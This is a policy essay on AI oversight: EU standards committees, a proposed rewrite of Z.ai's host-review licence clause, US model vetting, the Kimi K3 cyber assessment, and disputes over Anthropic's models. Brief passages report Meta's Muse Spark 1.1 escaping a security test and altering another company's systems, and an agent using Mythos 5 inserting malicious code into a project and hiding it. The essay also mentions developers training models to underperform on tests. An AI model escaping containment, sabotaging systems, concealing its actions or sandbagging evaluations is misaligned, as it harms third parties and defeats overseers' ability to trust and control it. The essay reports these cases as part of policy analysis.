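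Critics object that large companies can dominate the drafting of standards. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of the European AI committee, mostly through their public profiles. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Only 13 came from civil society. Microsoft had four current employees on the committee and Amazon had two. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries making similar points and said they all had the same line manager.

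Large companies also have an advantage before any vote. Kris Shrishak, who took part for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, told the group that drafting often starts with an empty page. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft, and the closer the standard stays to it, the less the company has to change.

The European Commission replies that technical standards need industry's knowledge, and that anyone can comment on a draft. It also funds the consumer organisation ANEC, with grants averaging €1.37 million a year for work on all kinds of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group responsible for that standard.

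The Commission also cites a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. This seems to contradict the campaigners' count, but the difference may come from how each classified consultants. Corporations alone employed 38 per cent of the people the campaigners found, so both majorities could be correct if most consultants described themselves as independent in the survey. Outsiders can't easily check, because CEN and CENELEC don't publish the members' employers and the Commission told the campaigners that it had no such list.

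Public comment is a weaker protection under the emergency measures. If CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote on a standard, they will address the comments in its next version, so even a correct objection can change nothing for years. Outsiders also can't see the agendas or minutes that would show how a company's wording got into the draft. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

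The main danger with a standard for hosts would be that a committee full of cloud companies may ask too little of its own members, whereas Z.ai's clause may let it ask too much of its competitors. Allied Tube showed how far companies will go to win a vote. Like the CA/Browser Forum, a forum for AI could hold separate votes, one for hosts and one for developers. Hospitals, insurers and others who bear the cost of attacks should have a third vote, because hosts and developers might otherwise agree on a standard that is cheap for both.

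### A different licence condition

Z.ai could rewrite its clause without waiting for a new standard. A plain-language version might read as follows.

1. This condition applies to a company that sells access to models and had more than $10 billion in revenue over the last 12 months. Parent companies and subsidiaries count together, but minority shareholders don't. The company may use GLM-5.3 internally without permission.
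2. Before selling access to GLM-5.3, the company must send Z.ai a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers its hosting service. The certifier must hold accreditation for that standard from a national accreditation body.
3. The company must also send a report in which an independent tester confirms that the service meets the public Misuse Annex. The annex sets tests and pass marks for vetting customers, detecting attacks, keeping logs, suspending accounts and preserving safeguards. Z.ai must publish a report on its own service under the same annex.
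4. Z.ai must answer within 15 working days. It may refuse only if a document is missing, expired, false or about a different service, and it must give its reasons in writing. If it doesn't answer in time, the company passes.
5. A company that Z.ai refuses may correct the fault and apply again, or appeal to an independent arbitrator, who must decide within 30 days.
6. A pass covers later GLM models for as long as both documents remain valid. If Z.ai has evidence of a serious danger, it may ask the arbitrator to suspend the pass, and the arbitrator must answer within two days.
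7. Z.ai may not require a payment or a commercial agreement before it accepts the documents.

The condition requires an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate instead of a SOC 2 report because the certificate reveals much less to a competitor. It leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 because the annex covers misuse more precisely.

| Point | Z.ai's clause | Alternative | What Z.ai would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Z.ai "reasonably" determines scope and method | A public standard and a public annex | The freedom to make special demands of one company |
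| Evidence | Not specified | A certificate and a test report | A close look at competitors' systems |
| Verdict | Z.ai judges the company's security | Z.ai checks that the documents are valid | The power to decide who is secure |
| Deadline | None | 15 working days | The power to delay |
| Appeal | None | An arbitrator decides within 30 days | The last word |
| Length of a pass | Not specified | As long as the documents are valid | A chance to renegotiate with each new model |
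| Internal use | No exemption | Free | Influence over companies that don't sell the model |
| Payment | Not mentioned | Separate from the security decision | A strong position in talks about revenue |

Most of these losses affect Z.ai's bargaining power, but some could affect security. If criminals learned to split an attack into thousands of harmless-looking requests from different accounts, the present clause would let Z.ai ask its next applicant about this immediately, whereas under the alternative it would have to revise the annex first. Z.ai could publish revisions twice a year, give hosts 90 days to comply, and rely on the arbitrator's power of suspension in emergencies, but it would still react more slowly than it can now.

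With an automatic pass, a busy team at Z.ai might also overlook a forged certificate. This risk is fairly small, because an accredited certifier and a tester would already have examined a genuine applicant, and Z.ai could still ask the arbitrator to suspend a pass based on false documents. Without the automatic pass, the deadline would do little to help a host whose application Z.ai ignored.

The annex is the hardest part because nobody has written it. Z.ai could publish a first version within a few weeks, using NIST's draft and Anthropic's list of evidence, and later hand it over to a forum with separate votes. At first, Z.ai would be writing the criteria for its competitors, but every applicant would see the same text in advance, and Z.ai would have to pass the tests too.

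Once the annex existed, hosts could prepare before a model came out. A host that sent both documents on 1 September 2026, a week after Z.ai published the weights, would have had an answer by 22 September, two weeks before AWS began selling GLM-5.3. A host without a misuse report would have to wait for the tests, but it would know what they were and could start them without asking Z.ai.

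## Government review of AI models

A government agency could write Z.ai's annex or take over the whole review. The agency wouldn't gain customers by failing a host, and courts and legislators could question its decisions. The United States, Britain and the European Union already examine AI models, but they focus on the companies that train the models. The American process also has some of the same faults as Z.ai's clause.

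### The American framework

President Trump set up the current American review on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to outside partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. That part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing, and the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

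Officials met the deadline and went through the scheme with companies on 4 August, but kept the text secret. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the scheme covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Various officials take part, and no single agency is in charge. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as joint leaders.

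A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on purpose, so the government has good reason to keep them secret. That doesn't justify hiding the procedure, as Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", Fortune (2026) reported. The White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

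The government's review has a time limit, unlike the review in Z.ai's clause, but developers can't read the criteria in advance and the order provides no appeal. Developers may also find it hard to decline. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk. In late June, before the scheme existed, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner individually.

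The White House added a softer measure in September, when six developers signed the joint commitment that includes a promise to hire external auditors. They also agreed to have a board committee review reports on their internal controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

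### A testing centre with little independence

The Commerce Department already had a centre for this work, CAISI. It had agreements with major developers to test their models before release for risks involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The June order gave the main decision to the NSA instead. Gizmodo, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, writes that some officials thought the order assigned CAISI's work to a new group. Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports.

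CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has filled in since. Two former officials said that the centre's managers had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others expect the closer connection to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, which could happen even if the critics are right.

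The centre, which the government has renamed CAISSI, published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July, so the order to stop publishing may have had exceptions or taken full effect later. If officials allow the centre to report weaknesses only in foreign models, the lack of a report on an American model is no evidence that the model is safe.

### The exemption for open-weight models

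The June order doesn't mention open-weight models. Officials left them out when they wrote the scheme, according to three people familiar with it (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Officials told companies that the scheme might cover open models later, according to Mitchell.

The White House gave no reason, but Tech Brew suggests two. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so reviewing them is less useful. The government also wants American companies to publish more open models to compete with cheap Chinese ones. A third explanation is that a voluntary scheme depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that such a scheme was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen.

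Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, makes a fuller case for the exemption in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). After a developer publishes a model, others fine-tune it, compress it and connect it to tools, so a government test of the original could be out of date within days. Users might still take the test as official approval. He also thinks large companies could absorb the cost and delay of compulsory testing more easily than small ones.

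Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University opposes the exemption for open-weight models in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the exemption, Meta could avoid review of 1.2 by publishing it, even if it behaved the same way. MacCarthy also argues that safeguards are worth having even if they are weak, since people can sometimes remove them from closed models too.

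MacCarthy has the better argument about testing capabilities. Evaluators can switch off a model's safeguards before testing, so the result still applies after somebody else removes them. Further training could make a model better at hacking than the test showed, but the result would still be a useful minimum. It also makes sense to test open models early, because Z.ai can't take GLM-5.3 back if somebody discovers a danger, whereas Anthropic can stop selling Claude. Oktenli's warning about false reassurance is a reason to publish a narrow finding about what the model can do rather than call it "approved".

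The exemption also becomes more important as open models improve. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found this year that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models had shrunk, according to Jack Clark in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with open models.

### The Kimi K3 evaluation

In July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Moonshot released it as a service on the 16th and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. The institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) on the 23rd, within a week of the release and before anyone could download the model.

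On ExploitBench, one of the tests, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Z.ai lists almost identical scores for the two models on its GLM-5.3 page, though it may have taken them from this assessment. Unlike the strongest closed models, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing.

The institutes' other test used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of ten.

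Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from under 1 per cent to about 44 per cent. That one success shows that the model can break into a small, poorly defended network without human help. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built-in route to the target.

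The institutes also found that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. This finding is useful to anyone hosting the model, who would have to supply the filters. The institutes had switched off the American closed models' usual filters, so the comparison measures the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

The assessment has other limits. The institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The American government also has an interest in showing that American models are ahead. Britain's participation reduces this concern a little, and outsiders can check much more themselves because both ExploitBench and Kimi K3's weights are public. Neither institute could profit from selling Kimi K3 or stop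 others from selling it. The assessment was therefore much less open to abuse than Z.ai's review, but it also had no direct consequences.

### The EU's rules for developers

The EU's AI Act has imposed rules on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the strictest cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

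GLM-5.3 could fall on either side of the threshold. The earlier GLM-5 used about 40 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on about 28.5 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24

That is about two thirds of the threshold. GLM-5.3 is a similar size but has had more training since.

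Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. Developers who publish the weights of less risky models are exempt from some documentation requirements, but only if the licence is free and open. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict use above a certain number of users or require a separate commercial licence for some uses. Z.ai's review clause resembles these restrictions, so Z.ai may have lost that exemption.

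The code of practice, unlike the Act itself, requires an outside evaluator, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need one if its model is similar to, and no riskier than, a model that has already been through the full process. It also doesn't need one if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. The second exception is reasonable while so few evaluators exist, but a developer could too easily qualify for it by offering unattractive terms.

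The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft were among the first to sign it in 2025, while Meta refused and no major Chinese developer signed. A developer that hasn't signed must show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting the Act's requirements.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to test a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, though withdrawal wouldn't affect existing copies of an open model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. CAISI (2026) puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. Since 3 per cent of that is about $3 million, the €15 million limit would apply, roughly a sixth of the company's revenue. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel,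 reduce or increase a fine, which gives developers a kind of independent review that neither Z.ai nor the American scheme offers.

### What governments require of hosts

Hosts have few duties under these rules. The AI Act puts the duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the company that developed the model and put it on the market. A host that sells GLM-5.3 unchanged doesn't become its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, a host that fine-tunes the model generally becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Hardly any customer's fine-tuning comes close to that threshold. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud companies to secure their own networks and services, but it isn't designed to detect customers who use AI to attack others.

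The American scheme doesn't cover hosts either, though in 2025 the Trump administration considered a rule that would have covered them. According to Axios, the rule would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breaches. Liability would give a host a strong reason to watch for misuse, because the host would pay for harm that otherwise falls on others. But no host can guarantee that a model will never help an attacker, so Amazon would probably have stopped selling Chinese models while foreign hosts kept selling them.

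MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail a safety review. He argues that this could work through Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because most people need one of them to get or run a large model. He accepts that American law can't easily reach foreign hosts, and proposes cooperating with China on a few narrow risks such as hacking. Oktenli opposes testing every open model but would still test high-risk systems as they run, including their tools, permissions and network access. Such a review could cover a host's filters and how it treats suspicious customers, which matter more to GLM-5.3's victims than another test of the model would.

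Neither Z.ai nor Amazon would be comfortable with the other's government as reviewer. Amazon could hardly let Chinese officials inspect its data centres, and Z.ai might suspect that an American agency would approve Amazon regardless of what it found. Both might accept an institute from a third country if it used published tests.

### The June order against Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump's order disclaimed compulsory licences for new models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. It was selling Mythos 5 again by August.

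The government tightened its policy as the hacking risks of new models became clear, according to 高. Its concern was serious because a foreign attacker can benefit from a model without obtaining its weights. A later UK AISI test gave that concern some support. MacCarthy reports that an agent using Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into an outside software project and then hide what it had done.

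The legal basis was weaker. Export rules normally apply when goods, software or technical information goes to a foreigner. When someone abroad uses Claude, the weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls or rents, and the user receives only the answers. The government could argue that the answers transfer a dangerous capability, but by the same reasoning many ordinary online services might count as exports.

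Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask how it assesses models and what had justified the restrictions on Anthropic. They wanted clear, public rules and complained of changing, improvised instructions. Within weeks, the government had made Anthropic withdraw two models that customers were already using but let its competitor OpenAI launch GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Mythos 5 may have been more dangerous, or the treatment may have differed just because GPT-5.6 wasn't out yet, but nobody outside the government can tell without published criteria.

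### The Pentagon's designation

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use Claude. It wanted assurances that they would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label can shut a company out of defence work, and the government normally reserves it for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage or use for spying.

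In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

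The government's argument is partly persuasive. An army can't easily rely on software that its supplier could alter or withdraw during an operation, and voters have a better claim than a company to decide what the army does. But suppliers can alter or withdraw almost any software they update remotely, and a buyer that dislikes the terms can choose another supplier. Anthropic can reasonably object that the label punished it for negotiating. The California court looked at the government's motive, while the appeals court looked mainly at the security risk. A decision can have both a bad motive and a plausible security reason.

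The Pentagon is a customer, so its review of Anthropic is closer to a second-party audit than a neutral inspection. It wanted Claude on its own terms, much as Z.ai may want a share of Amazon's revenue, and a security finding gave it a way to pressure Anthropic. Anthropic could sue the government under established law and get a ruling within months, but a host that Z.ai refuses would first have to work out which country's courts could hear the case.

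### Proposals for a law

Congress could replace these improvised measures with a permanent system. By August the House of Representatives had a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to 高. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording imprecise and said it would rewrite it.

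In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block risky training. According to 高, Google has proposed an industry-backed body under federal supervision to check voluntary audits.

| Scheme or proposal | Who evaluates | Must evaluators have a licence? | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Government agencies | No, officials do the work | Nobody under the order itself |
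| September commitment | Auditors the developer hires | No | Nobody |
| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators without a licence | No | A court, at the government's request |
| Amodei's November outline | Outside testers and evaluators inside the companies | Not settled | The government |
| Google's plan | Auditors, with checks by the supervised body | Not settled | Nobody, because the audits are voluntary |

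Licensing evaluators would stop a developer from hiring an incompetent or friendly firm and calling its review independent. But whoever issues the licences would gain influence over the findings. An evaluator that embarrassed the White House might worry that its licence wouldn't be renewed, and the recent history of CAISI makes that worry realistic. An accreditation body outside the government, like those that oversee ISO certifiers, would reduce this risk.

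Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved in blocking decisions, after a letter from one department led it to switch off two models. But "imminent" is a hard standard to meet for a model that hasn't been released. It would work especially badly for open-weight models, because the government would have to prove its case before publication, when it has the least evidence. A better rule would let an agency delay a release for a few weeks on published grounds, and require it to get a court's approval for a longer delay.

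Every company in this debate would gain from some version of the rules. Anthropic sells closed models and can afford extensive testing, so rules that also cover open models would burden some of its cheaper competitors. Amodei opposes a ban on open models but wants tests for any sufficiently powerful model, open or closed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to serve itself. Yet the plan would make Anthropic wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

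The opponents of testing have interests too. MacCarthy attributes the exemption for open models partly to a campaign by Nvidia, which sells the chips needed to run them, and by an association of smaller technology companies. Meta and Microsoft also joined an alliance in favour of open models. OpenAI wants a single federal standard instead of differing state laws, which would reduce its legal costs. Legislators need these companies' technical knowledge, but they could require each company to publish the text it proposes. Anthropic's draft became public only because somebody leaked it.
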